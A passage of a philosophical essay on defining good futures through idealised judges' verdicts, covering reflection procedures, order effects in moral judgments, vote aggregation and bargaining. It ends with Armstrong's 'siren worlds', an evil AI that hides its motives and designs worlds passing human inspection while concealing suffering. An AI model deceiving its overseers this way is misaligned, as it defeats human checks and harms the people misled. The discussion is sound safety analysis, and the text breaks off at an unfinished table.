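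Other replies defend the use of equilibrium. In the discussion of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, one commenter calls self-consistency a necessary condition that many possible goals for an AI system fail, and says nobody proposes it as the goal itself. The commenter adds that a person can look for a stable point by some method other than repeated steps. Another commenter recommends running several processes in parallel when any one of them could go wrong. If a hundred copies of the mother reflected separately and one absent-mindedly stopped caring about the captives, the other ninety-nine would expose the error. But a cause that affected every copy, such as exhaustion from caring, could make all hundred stop, and then none would expose it.

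There may also be nothing to converge on. One of Armstrong's readers suspects that people's values are adaptations to their surroundings, including their culture, and will keep changing as long as the surroundings do. He would rather ask what process of change people want than what final state they want. That seems sensible for a society, but it is difficult to turn into a test. If a process is acceptable whenever people's values adapt to events, then a slow slide into lying on the ground is acceptable too.

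Another reader points out that reflection uses up resources. If the universe allows only a limited number of years of computation, then at some point it is better to act on the morality one has than to spend the remaining time improving it. A judge might then stop because she has run out of time, and her last verdict might not be stable.

### Who picks the procedure

The example of the three populations shows that the result can depend on the rules of reflection. A designer could choose those rules without regard to the judge's attitudes towards them, or could base the choice on the attitudes the judge has now or would have after some idealisation.

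The most plausible rule that ignores her attitudes is to give her all the facts and make sure she understands them. After that, she has no reason to wait for new information. But the judge of the three populations already knows every relevant fact about them. She doesn't know which verdict to give up, and more facts won't help her decide.

She could borrow rules from subjects where people can check their answers. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because simple theories have often turned out to be true. If moral truths exist independently of the judge, simplicity might be a guide to them too. But if her verdict is what makes a future good, she can't prefer a simple morality on the grounds that it is more likely to match an independent truth. She needs some other reason to choose it over one that fits more of her intuitions. Proposals to have many copies of the judge debate and then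 vote face the same difficulty. Somebody has to choose the voting rule, and an argument that one rule is fairest will probably rest on a value that the vote was meant to test.

The second approach avoids imposing anything on her, because the designer uses the rules she already accepts. But she may not have any settled rules. The mother might trust her first reaction to cruelty but distrust her first reaction to anything unfamiliar, and the future she is judging might be both cruel and unfamiliar. She can't resolve this conflict by her preferred method, because the conflict is about which method to prefer. Her answer might even depend on the weather or on which book she read last.

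It is also unclear why her views about method should outrank her other views. Imagine a man who wants a colleague to fail and wishes he didn't want that. Most people would hope the wish prevails, but both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should. Similarly, if following her method would require the mother to abandon something she cherishes, she may reasonably conclude that the method is at fault. An approach that treats her present choice of method as final rules out that conclusion. Some people would choose a method that closes off inquiry early, and their verdicts would be stable only because they no longer considered reasons to change them.

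It is tempting to say that those people would choose a better method if they had thought about it more. That leads to the third approach, on which the right procedure is the one the judge would choose after idealisation. But her choice may depend on how we idealise her. If the answer is "by the right procedure", we get a circle:

> P is the right procedure if the judge would choose P after reflecting by P

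Too many procedures satisfy this condition. A machine that rewires people to want only to lie on the ground can also make them grateful for the rewiring.

A second procedure could check the first, but then a third would have to check the second. If the standard is what ten copies of the judge would conclude after a thousand years, one can ask why it isn't what a hundred copies would conclude after a million. Someone who only wants good advice needn't worry about this, since ten copies with a thousand years would probably advise her better than she could advise herself. But the constitutive use needs one procedure whose output *makes* futures good, and it seems possible to improve on any procedure we name.

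A more modest version takes small steps. The designer begins with changes that almost anyone would welcome, such as sleep and safety from threats, and lets the slightly improved judge choose the next change. At every stage, the person who chooses closely resembles the person who lives with the choice, so nobody has to trust a change as large as the one from Joe to galaxy Joe. This seems to be the best option, but the result still depends on the order of the changes. An early change may strengthen one of the mother's conflicting desires, which then has more influence over later changes. The effect is easier to see in a group, where whoever gains power in the first round helps write the rules for the second.

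One could also give up the search for an authoritative procedure. The mother would then treat the results of different procedures as advice and decide how much to listen to each. This is a reasonable way to live, but it is less helpful to a designer, who has to write some procedure into C, the conditions under which the judge decides. That choice is a value judgment that the process doesn't test.

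The choice of procedure would matter much less if every reasonable procedure led to the same verdict, and perhaps they do. Only someone whose values are still unformed can rely on this without risk, because if the procedures don't converge, all outcomes are equally acceptable to them. A woman who is certain that people should not be held captive has something to lose, because deferring to a procedure might lead her to abandon that belief.

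### Insight and mind-hacking

Some steps of reflection seem to change a person without showing her anything. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but turns most of its readers into egoists. The mother, who thinks of herself as generous, learns that it would convert her as well. She now says that reading it would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would say that it had opened her eyes. She can predict that later opinion perfectly, but this doesn't settle whether she should read the book.

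A few weeks in a machine that produces bliss might have a similar effect. Users come out convinced that nothing else matters as much, and they reach that conclusion through the same reward system that makes people love travel, good food and each other. It is hard to say whether they have become addicted or have discovered how good an experience can be.

When the verdict is evidence of an independent truth, we can at least ask whether a kind of influence tends to lead people towards that truth. On the constitutive use, we need a different test. One candidate is whether the influence would have worked with any message. If an orator could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily, or a pattern of flashing lights could have persuaded her of anything, then she doesn't hold her new belief because of its merits. But this test also counts against ordinary attachments, such as love of one's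 home city, which few of us regard as mind-hacking. And it doesn't rule out the novel, because the novel makes people egoists through what it says.

Asking for the mother's consent in advance would protect her from the novel, but it would also let people avoid changes they need. A slave owner who suspected that a year of friendship with enslaved people would turn him against slavery could refuse that year for that very reason.

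A third test is whether someone who has changed can explain the change to someone who hasn't. It counts in favour of insight if the new egoists can give reasons that persuade people who have never opened the book, and it is suspicious if only the book persuades anyone. But the man who had never eaten pineapple couldn't learn what he was missing from a conversation, so some real insights will probably fail this test, along with a great deal of manipulation.

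The judge could take precautions instead of relying on a test. For example, she could have copies of herself explore a dangerous idea in a locked room, and let their conclusions out only if they passed a lie detector while saying that nothing had gone wrong. The lie detector would catch a copy who knew she had been damaged, but not one whom the idea had thoroughly converted, because that copy would sincerely report that all was well.

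### What philosophers do when they reflect

Professional philosophers have a lot of practice reflecting on hypothetical cases, so their verdicts ought to be unusually stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The best known involve a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path.

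People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then call Switch about equally bad. People who see Switch first tend to accept it, but they don't go on to accept Push. The philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's.

The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a 2012 blog post by Schwitzgebel, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters arranged two pairs of scenarios to shift opinion in the same direction, acceptance was 70% with one arrangement and 28% with the other. Ethics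 specialists with doctorates were hardly steadier, at 62% and 29%.

Some order effects are reasonable, because an earlier case can teach a person something relevant to a later one. That justification is weaker here, since every philosopher had read all the scenarios before reaching the question about the doctrine.

A commenter on the post asks how this differs from good method, if the proper way to find principles is to work out which ones underlie our judgments about cases. That fairly describes half of reflective equilibrium. In the other half, principles correct judgments, and a critic of the method would have to say what is wrong with that half too. Schwitzgebel replies that principles chosen after the fact may even be true, but he objects that the judgments behind them varied with the order of the questions, which the philosophers themselves would consider irrelevant. On this evidence,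 a judge could follow Rawls's procedure honestly and still end up with a principle whose real source was that order.

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked some participants to stop and think, which the 2012 study had not done. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each scenario and other ways to describe it, and made them wait 15 seconds before each question. Participants rated Switch along with either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. They also answered versions of the disease problem.

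| Response | One version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same rating for Push and Switch | 24% with Switch first | 45% with Push first |
| Same rating for Drop and Switch | 46% with Switch first | 70% with Drop first |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% with "saved" wording | 79% with "die" wording |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% with "saved" wording | 83% with "die" wording |

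Reflection did not detectably shrink any of these gaps, so verdicts still depended on the order of the scenarios. The instructions did have some effect. Participants in the reflection group took a median of 98 seconds over their first boxcar scenario, compared with 49 in the other group, and they gave the two boxcar cases the same rating less often (39% of the time, compared with 54%).

About 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the boxcar problem and the double effect before they took part, and the order of the cases affected them no less than the others. So we apparently can't rely on a judge's own report that her verdict has stopped changing. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The figures for the remaining philosophers were 42% and 52%, although the difference between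 the groups may be due to chance.

The result about principles did not hold up as well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, so the earlier effect did not reappear. But only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original study's, too few for a proper comparison. The safest conclusion is that order strongly affects verdicts on cases and may or may not affect the principles people draw from them.

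*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople in a large online study. Both groups were biased overall, but the philosophers were less biased in two of the five cases, including one that simply contrasted saving with killing. The groups did not differ significantly in the other three. These results suggest that training may help a little with first reactions, but they don't show what further thought would add, because the study tested intuitive judgments.

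When people reflect, they may also defend a verdict they never gave. In experiments on choice blindness by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Many didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they had preferred the face they were given. In a later version, the researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and many participants argued for the opposite of what they had just said. So even if the mother finds good reasons for her verdict on Sunday, she might have found equally good reasons for the other one.

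Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people much more time. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. They repeat the survey at the end, usually after a day or a weekend. Opinions often shift, which shows that the first answers weren't stable, but repeating the survey once can't show whether the new answers are. It also can't show whether a participant changed her mind because she learned something or because she liked the people at her table.

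It is hard to find out where reflection leads by comparing people who reflect a lot with people who don't. *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, a preregistered experiment with ten philosophical thought experiments, starts from this problem. Reflective people often give different answers, but it is often unclear whether reflection is the cause, since they may also differ in education or temperament. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't tell us what the mother would think if she reflected more.

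### From two minutes to the limit

Ninety-eight seconds is very short compared with the thousand years of an idealised procedure. A test that short can show that order effects exist near the start and that a little thought doesn't remove them, but not whether they would last through longer reflection.

The 2015 results are consistent with two possibilities for how longer reflection would affect the 21-point gap between 24% and 45%. If each hour of reflection halved the influence of order, the gap would fall below one point after five hours, but a study with a 15-second delay would detect almost no reduction. If people instead used their first verdicts to choose a principle and then judged every later case by it, the gap would stay at 21 points indefinitely or grow.

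A longer experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the cases in one order or the other, have them reflect for an hour a week over several months, and measure the gap between the groups each month. If everyone stops changing their minds but the gap remains, reflection has led people to different stable points. Researchers who checked only whether each person had stopped changing her mind would count this as a success.

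The order in which philosophers first met such cases may have influenced their verdicts for decades. In an article he quotes in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka considers a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five people. Many philosophers think turning the boxcar is permissible there, and Otsuka suggests this may be because they first met the variant alongside the ordinary side-track case. He showed his students a case like Push and then a looping version of it, before they had seen the ordinary case. On a show of hands, most of those willing to give an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case. If Otsuka is right, years of expert argument have not removed the effect of the order in which the cases happened to be published.

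Schwitzgebel answers that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and found no strong relation between the order in which an author presents the cases and what the author concludes. That is mildly reassuring, but an author may present the cases in a different order than she first encountered them.

Another reader asks what would happen if philosophers learned about order effects and then had a chance to reconsider. Schwitzgebel doesn't know, but he thinks the knowledge might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making people more anxious to appear consistent. Even if their answers became steady, he adds, they might be steady in the wrong way. Someone who decided always to give both cases the same rating would have matching ratings in either order, even if that was a bad rule.

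So experiments lasting a few minutes or days can show that a verdict is unstable more easily than they can show that it is stable. If a verdict flips when someone swaps the order of two paragraphs, it is not stable under that amount of reflection, and a designer who uses real people as judges has to deal with that now. If it doesn't flip, we know only that this particular change didn't affect it.

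### Stable enough for the clearest cases

A defender can accept all of this and still claim that some verdicts hardly change. The boxcar ratings give some support to this. Participants used a scale from 1 for extremely good to 7 for extremely bad, with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order changed its average rating from slightly good to slightly bad. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The order affected how bad people thought Push was, but on average they thought it bad either way, which is enough for a yes-or-no standard.

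The standard could use this difference by sorting futures into three groups:

- futures that the judge approves of at the end of every permitted path of reflection
- futures that she rejects at the end of every permitted path
- futures on which the paths disagree, or on which some path never settles

People then only have to agree on a range of reasonable procedures, without identifying the one correct procedure. A future filled with torture goes in the second group, because it is very hard to think of a reasonable way to reflect that would lead the mother to approve of it. The trial with the fee probably goes in the third group, and when she kept changing her mind for a week, she was responding accurately to a difficult case.

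We still have to decide which paths to permit. If we permit brainwashing, some path will lead us to approve of torture, and the second group will be empty. But excluding flagrant brainwashing is much easier than deciding whether a novel about egoism counts as insight, and the clearest verdicts should stay the same whatever we decide about the novel.

The defence is stronger for rejection than for approval. A single reasonable path that ends in a "no" keeps a future out of the first group, and people find something to dislike in nearly every complete future described to them. A designer may therefore be able to use reflection to identify many catastrophes with confidence, but hardly any futures to aim for. That is still useful for avoiding the worst outcomes.

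A verdict can also stay the same on every path of reflection because every path starts from the same mistake. A medieval court might have reflected for years, in any order, and still agreed that no country could prosper under a ruler without God's blessing. Clear cases are most trustworthy when judges who start from very different convictions agree on them, so a designer who wants to rely on clear cases needs more than one judge.

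## Combining the verdicts of people who disagree

Suppose the mother approves of the trial that paid poor volunteers, while the widow of one of the 40 who died rejects it. Both know all the facts, both have reflected for months, and neither changes her mind. The standard says a future is good if *people* would call it good, which doesn't settle a case like this, so the designer has to add a rule for combining verdicts. Write vᵢ(w) = 1 if group i calls future w good and 0 if it doesn't. Give each group a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose a threshold t:

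> w ∈ G exactly when a₁v₁(w) + a₂v₂(w) + ... + aₙvₙ(w) ≥ t

Equal weights and t = 1 give unanimity. Equal weights and a threshold just above one half give majority rule.

Unanimity protects the widow, because nobody can impose a future on her that she rejects. But it also gives a veto to a group that rejects the cure out of spite or to win a concession. If no future passes, the world presumably carries on as it is, which suits people who are already doing well. Majority rule removes the veto, but a majority may approve of a future in which it enslaves everyone else. A majority can also do harm without being cruel. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

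Separate yes-or-no votes on each future do avoid the circular rankings that majority votes can produce, like the one the judge of the three populations reached on her own.

### When each group endorses 60% of futures

Suppose each group endorses 60% of futures, independently of the others. With three groups, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of futures get unanimous approval. Another 43.2% get approval from exactly two groups, so 64.8% have majority approval. With twenty groups, the share with unanimous approval falls to about 0.004%, or one future in 27,000, while the share with majority approval rises to 75.5%.

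Majority rule exaggerates whichever way the groups lean. If each group endorses only 40% of futures, a majority of groups endorses 35.2% of them when there are three groups and about 13% when there are twenty. People find something to dislike in most complete futures, so 40% may be the more realistic figure.

Real verdicts are correlated, since nearly everyone dislikes torture and likes being healthy. We can model this simply by assuming that all the groups give the same verdict on some share of futures and judge the rest independently. Each group still endorses 60% of futures overall.

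| Share of futures with a common verdict | Unanimous, 3 groups | Majority, 3 groups | Unanimous, 20 groups | Majority, 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% | 64.8% | 0.004% | 75.5% |
| Half | 40.8% | 62.4% | 30.0% | 67.8% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Common verdicts greatly raise the share of futures that every group approves of and slightly lower the share that a majority approves of. Opposed verdicts do the reverse. Suppose there are three groups, each pair approves of a different 30% of futures that the third group rejects, and nobody approves of the remaining 10%. Each group then approves of 60% of futures and a majority approves of 90%, but no future has the approval of all three. Humanity probably has common verdicts on the worst futures and opposed ones on questions such as which god to worship.

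When verdicts serve as evidence, correlation between them makes agreement easier to reach but less informative. If each group wrongly approves of 10% of bad futures, three groups that err independently will all approve of only 0.1% of them, while three groups with the same blind spot will all approve of the full 10%.

### Adding up how much people care

A yes-or-no vote gives the widow no more say than a stranger who mildly prefers the other outcome. The designer could instead give more weight to people with more at stake, or add up how much everyone gains and loses. In correspondence that Gardels quotes, Russell defends a simple version of the second approach, in which an AI system maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. He argues that this respects plural values, because a choice that affects only Chinese people will reflect their values, and likewise for Americans. When a choice affects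 both groups, somebody has to make trade-offs under any method.

A sum needs a common scale, though, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, study this for one person who is unsure which moral view is right, but the arithmetic is the same for three groups. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with a restored natural world. Set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for everybody:

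| Future | Value has no limits | Value has limits both ways | Only good has a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A gamble with a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future is worth 0.6 to each of the first two groups and about −999 to the last. The average is about −333, so the last group alone determines the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a scale built by comparing the views in pairs, and on that scale a similar gamble scores higher than a much safer option.

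They think it is a mistake to set the scale by the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the scale were set this way, that discovery would have cut the influence of people who see no limit to value by a factor of a billion in any choice with stakes of a familiar size, even though their values had not changed.

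### Bargains and separate shares

Bargaining needs no common scale. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, each group has a fallback dᵢ, which is what it would get without a deal, and the groups choose the future that maximises the product of their gains:

> (u₁(w) − d₁) × (u₂(w) − d₂)

Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 galaxies and each values every galaxy equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, they take 50 each. If Alice would get 60 by fighting and Bob 20, she takes 70 and he takes 30. Both gain, which is the main argument for bargaining, but the deal gives more to whoever would win the fight.

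It also rewards threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat them unless he gives up galaxies. If her threat lowers his fallback from 20 to −20, she takes 90 galaxies and he keeps 10, even though she never harms an animal. If she carries out the threat, the future may be worse than if the two had never met.

Giving each group its own share of the future can work better than any vote, because groups often want different things. If one group would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and another wants as many happy beings as possible, the second can have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, so each side gets nearly everything it wants. Groups can also share "hybrid" goods. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build one society whose members have both.

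Forethought expects such trades to be hard when each group wants as much as possible of something very specific. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists, even though the two religious views look more alike. Bargains that would be easy today may also become difficult later, because very rich groups may have already satisfied their modest wants and care only about getting more galaxies.

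This standard makes verdicts harder to combine because each group has to judge the whole future. If each group gets its own galaxy and one uses it for torture, a group that thinks torture is wrong everywhere will reject that future, however pleasant its own galaxy is. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, thinks people might agree, after careful thought, to give each mind its own fantasy realm. That could work only if people stopped minding what happened in the other realms.

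### How narrow the target is

Whether 60% is a sensible figure depends on what "good" means. If a future only has to be far better than the present, common-sense utopia would presumably count as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a much stricter standard, calling a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, meaning that it is at least as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction. They argue that only a narrow range of futures meets this standard.

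Part of their argument is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise splendid future. Its people might be happy and free but treat digital minds as property, or they might misunderstand what makes a life go well. In a toy model, value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.07.

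Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through theories of value one at a time. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that fills the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible. If good and bad each have a limit and we count them separately, using even one part in 10²² of the universe's resources for something bad can stop a future from being mostly great. They think the views that are easier to satisfy have serious problems.

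In reply to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), Carl Shulman objects that if value were so fragile, any improvement would still leave many other factors wrong, so the worlds worth working for would be those where things tend to go right together. MacAskill answers that this is true of a hundred factors but perhaps not of five. Moorhouse adds that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value even if no single factor improves on average. In the five-factor model, perfect correlation raises the expected value from about 3% to about 17%, for the same reason that correlated verdicts make unanimity easier.

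*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model because its values never fall below zero, although a future full of suffering could easily be worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse grants that the series leaves such futures out. He also warns against reading "a tiny fraction of the best" as "barren", because such a future could still be wildly better than today's world. This matters here because the standard is whether a future is good, not whether a better one was possible. A narrow target is a problem mainly for judges who call a future good only if it comes close to the best.

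### Whether reflection brings people together

If everyone who reflected for long enough gave the same verdict, the rule for combining verdicts would hardly matter. People already agree on a great deal, but Forethought doubts that this will last. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people with different aims agree on them. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who wants pure bliss and someone who wants her preferences satisfied may want very different worlds. Some agreement also results from pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

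People have also done very little reflecting so far, so views that are close together now may be far apart after much more reflection. In a simple model where views drift at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the amount of reflection, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average. But the model assumes that good arguments don't pull people in any particular direction, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

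Forethought's main argument tries to work whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are, they may be so strange that people refuse to learn them or act on them. If there aren't, nothing makes different people reach the same view after reflection. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best. MacAskill (2025), in the collected series *Better Futures*, says that someone who denies objective moral facts can still take "the correct view" to mean the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection.

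Replies to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, are more hopeful. One reader, OscarD, suggests that richer and happier people have more attention to spare for ethics, and that a few people who really seek the good could influence everyone else over many generations. According to Forethought's figures, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, which counts against the first suggestion. Moorhouse responds to the second that bad views may spread more easily than good ones.

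A participant in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept that many kinds of mind would discover, thinks that recent AI models understand what it is to be good and no longer merely mirror human values. If so, different kinds of mind might come to agree about what is good. But these models learned from human writing, so their agreement with people is weak evidence of what an independent mind would conclude.

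MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will have an expected value of 5–10% of the best feasible one, leaving aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He had previously put it below 1%. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that some people reach the right view and then trade with the rest. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that this requires an unusual situation where only some people are right but those people hold significant power. It also questions whether people come to hold correct moral views through reflection.

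Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to ranking futures in advance, because people find out what is worth wanting by arguing with each other. A designer could meet this objection by having the panel argue before it votes. She could also ask the panel to endorse a starting point instead of a final outcome, since people who could never agree on what the year 3026 should be like might agree on where to start. MacAskill calls one such starting point "viatopia", a state in which society keeps many futures open and makes major decisions thoughtfully.

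### Egan's problem of non-convergence

If approval makes a future good, lasting disagreement threatens the definition. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses this problem for theories like Lewis's, on which something is a value if we are disposed to respond to it in a certain way. If "we" means everyone, and people are disposed to respond to different things, then perhaps nothing is a value and all our talk about values is mistaken. If each person's dispositions determine only her own values, things can be valuable for the mother or for the widow, but nothing is simply valuable.

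If a future must be judged good unanimously, people who disagree about everything leave G empty, so no future is good. If each group has its own G instead, the trial is good for one group and bad for another, and the question of whether it was good has no answer.

Egan's relativist answer keeps a single idea of value but lets the truth of a value judgment depend on who makes it. If the mother and the widow both think "I am left-handed", they have the same thought in the relevant sense, but it may be true of one and false of the other. On this account, thinking that the trial was good is a little like that, because it involves thinking that one is disposed to value it. In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, Egan (2021) describes the idea that such views share, which is that people can think very different things about a subject and each be largely right.

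It is then hard to say what the two women disagree about. If "good" meant "approved of by me", they would not contradict each other, just as one person who says "I'm hungry" does not contradict another who says "I'm not". Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, considers two alternatives meant to avoid this result and argues that both fall short. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) returns to Firth's ideal observer. If both women are making claims about how the same observer would react, at most one is right.

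Relativism may explain how the mother and the widow can both be right, but it doesn't help a designer choose. Only one future will happen, and both women will have to live in it.

### Who is on the panel

Every rule so far assumes we know whose verdicts to count. A small panel can miss a view. If 1% of people hold some view, a random panel of ten has about a 90% chance of including none of them, while a panel of a thousand will almost certainly include some. Forethought has a similar worry about concentrated power, since nobody can trade on behalf of a view that no powerful person holds.

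Animals can't read a description of a future or object to it. Forethought notes that much past progress came from mistreated groups who spoke up for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do that. A human proxy could report which conditions a chicken prefers, but not its opinion of the next century, because it has none. If animals aren't represented among the judges, their treatment depends on how much the human judges care. That might be enough if a minority cares a lot and can easily persuade the others, or pay them a little, to treat animals better.

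The designer could ask the adults that children will become, since they will understand the description, but the future being judged will have helped shape those adults. Someone who grows up among people who lie on the ground, for example, may approve of it. The reversal that exposes attachment to the present would help here too, if the designer asked the adults from each future whether they would rather have grown up in another.

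It is harder to decide whether to count the verdicts of people who will exist only if a particular future happens. If they have no say, the adults of 2026 could approve of a future in which they themselves live well but leave their great-grandchildren a ruined world. Giving them a full vote would let a future pass because it creates enough contented people. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this concern about digital minds, which could soon hold most of the votes if each had one. A million digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber 8 billion people after 13 months, and their designers could have made them to approve.

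One compromise is to let the people a future would create object to it but not vote for it. Great-grandchildren who would live in a ruined future could then block it, and creating contented people would not add votes in a future's favor. The compromise still fails if somebody designs minds that never complain, however badly their lives go. The panel of present people would have to find out how those minds became content and decide whether their lack of complaints is evidence that the future is good.

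## Searching for futures that pass the test

The judges and panels discussed so far evaluate a future they are given. A designer aiming for a good future also needs a way to find candidates, and how she finds them affects how far she can trust a "yes".

### Screening ordinary candidates

In the simplest case, a judge reviews 10,000 futures that nobody has selected with her in mind. One in a hundred is good. She accepts 95% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones.

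| | Candidates | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 100 | 95 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 198 |

Of the 293 futures she accepts, 95 are good, or about 32%. That is much better than 1%, but a designer who brought about one of the 293 at random would still probably get a bad future. If a second judge were equally accurate and didn't tend to make the same mistakes, checking the 293 again would leave about 90 good futures and 4 bad ones, so about 96% would be good.

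Suppose the judge gives each future a mark out of 100, and the designer picks the one with the highest mark. In a small search this probably helps, since good futures tend to get higher marks. But suppose also that one candidate in a million is bad and gets full marks, while no good future gets more than 95. A search of 10,000 futures has about a 1% chance of including one of these bad futures. A search of 10 million will include about ten, even though the judge is just as accurate and such futures are just as rare. A designer who picks at random from the roughly 293,000 accepted futures has a 1 in 29,300 chance of picking one of the ten, but if she picks the highest mark, she almost certainly gets one.

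A yes-or-no standard can have the same problem, even though it doesn't use marks. A system that is unsure how the judge would answer has to estimate the probability of a "yes" for each future. If it then chooses the future with the highest probability, it is ranking futures by how likely she would be to approve of them.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong (2014) argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that a search through all possible futures would go wrong in this way. He begins with an evil superintelligent AI that has hidden its motives from its makers. They allow it only to propose future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect each world, and if they approve, the plan goes ahead and works. The AI must do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

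The inspectors rely on what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the questions they would ask, the statistics they would look at and any scheme for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future, so the AI can design a world that satisfies all of them and put as much suffering as possible where the criteria wouldn't detect it. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

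He describes how he might come to favor such a world. At first it would look complicated, wrong and scary, but something about it would seem to deserve a closer look. The longer he looked, the more he would seem to learn about his own values, including some he had never put into words, and each doubt would end up as another reason to approve. Yudkowsky reported something similar when he filled in the details of a world that had offended him. A good but strange future might also shock a judge at first and appeal to her later, so she can't use that pattern to tell a good future from a siren world.

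The evil AI is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, they belong to W, the set of all futures, and a search through all of W will find them even though nobody designed them.

### Marketing worlds and Goodhart's law

Siren worlds should be rarer than good ones because they require both suffering and the machinery to conceal it, which a happy world doesn't need. If deliberate concealment were the only danger, the top-ranked futures might be mostly good.

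Armstrong thinks the top places would go to another kind of world, which he calls a marketing world. It is designed to win as much approval as possible. It has no evil purpose, but anything that doesn't help win approval suffers. He imagines two superintelligences competing for a higher score from an observer. One looks after independent, happy people and doesn't compel them to do anything. The other has puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything, and the observer can't tell that they are puppets. The puppets will probably score higher on whatever scale the observer uses, because happy people don't spend all their time proving their happiness to strangers.

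More checks don't remove the problem. If the designer filters worlds with a summary, then an automated check, then a human inspector, the search finds worlds that pass the first two and look appealing to the inspector.

Armstrong treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Patients' smiles may be a fair sign that a hospital ward is well run, until the hospital starts paying nurses by the smile. A commenter on his post connects the argument to a classification by Garrabrant, which distinguishes several ways this can happen:

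- **Regressional:** the top scorer is partly lucky. If quality and random error contribute equally to the marks, a future 20 marks above average is, on average, only 10 marks better than average.
- **Extremal:** a link between the measure and the goal that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones.
- **Adversarial:** somebody exploits the measure on purpose.

With regressional error, the designer is disappointed but still gets a future that is better than average. Marketing worlds are more dangerous because they are extremal errors, and the evil AI's siren world is an adversarial one.

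### How many worlds to search

In the comments, Armstrong supposes, for illustration, that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. These deceptive worlds outrank the acceptable ones, so a designer who picks the top-ranked world gets a deceptive one whenever the search includes any.

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Deceptive worlds expected | What the designer gets |
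| --- | --- | --- | --- |
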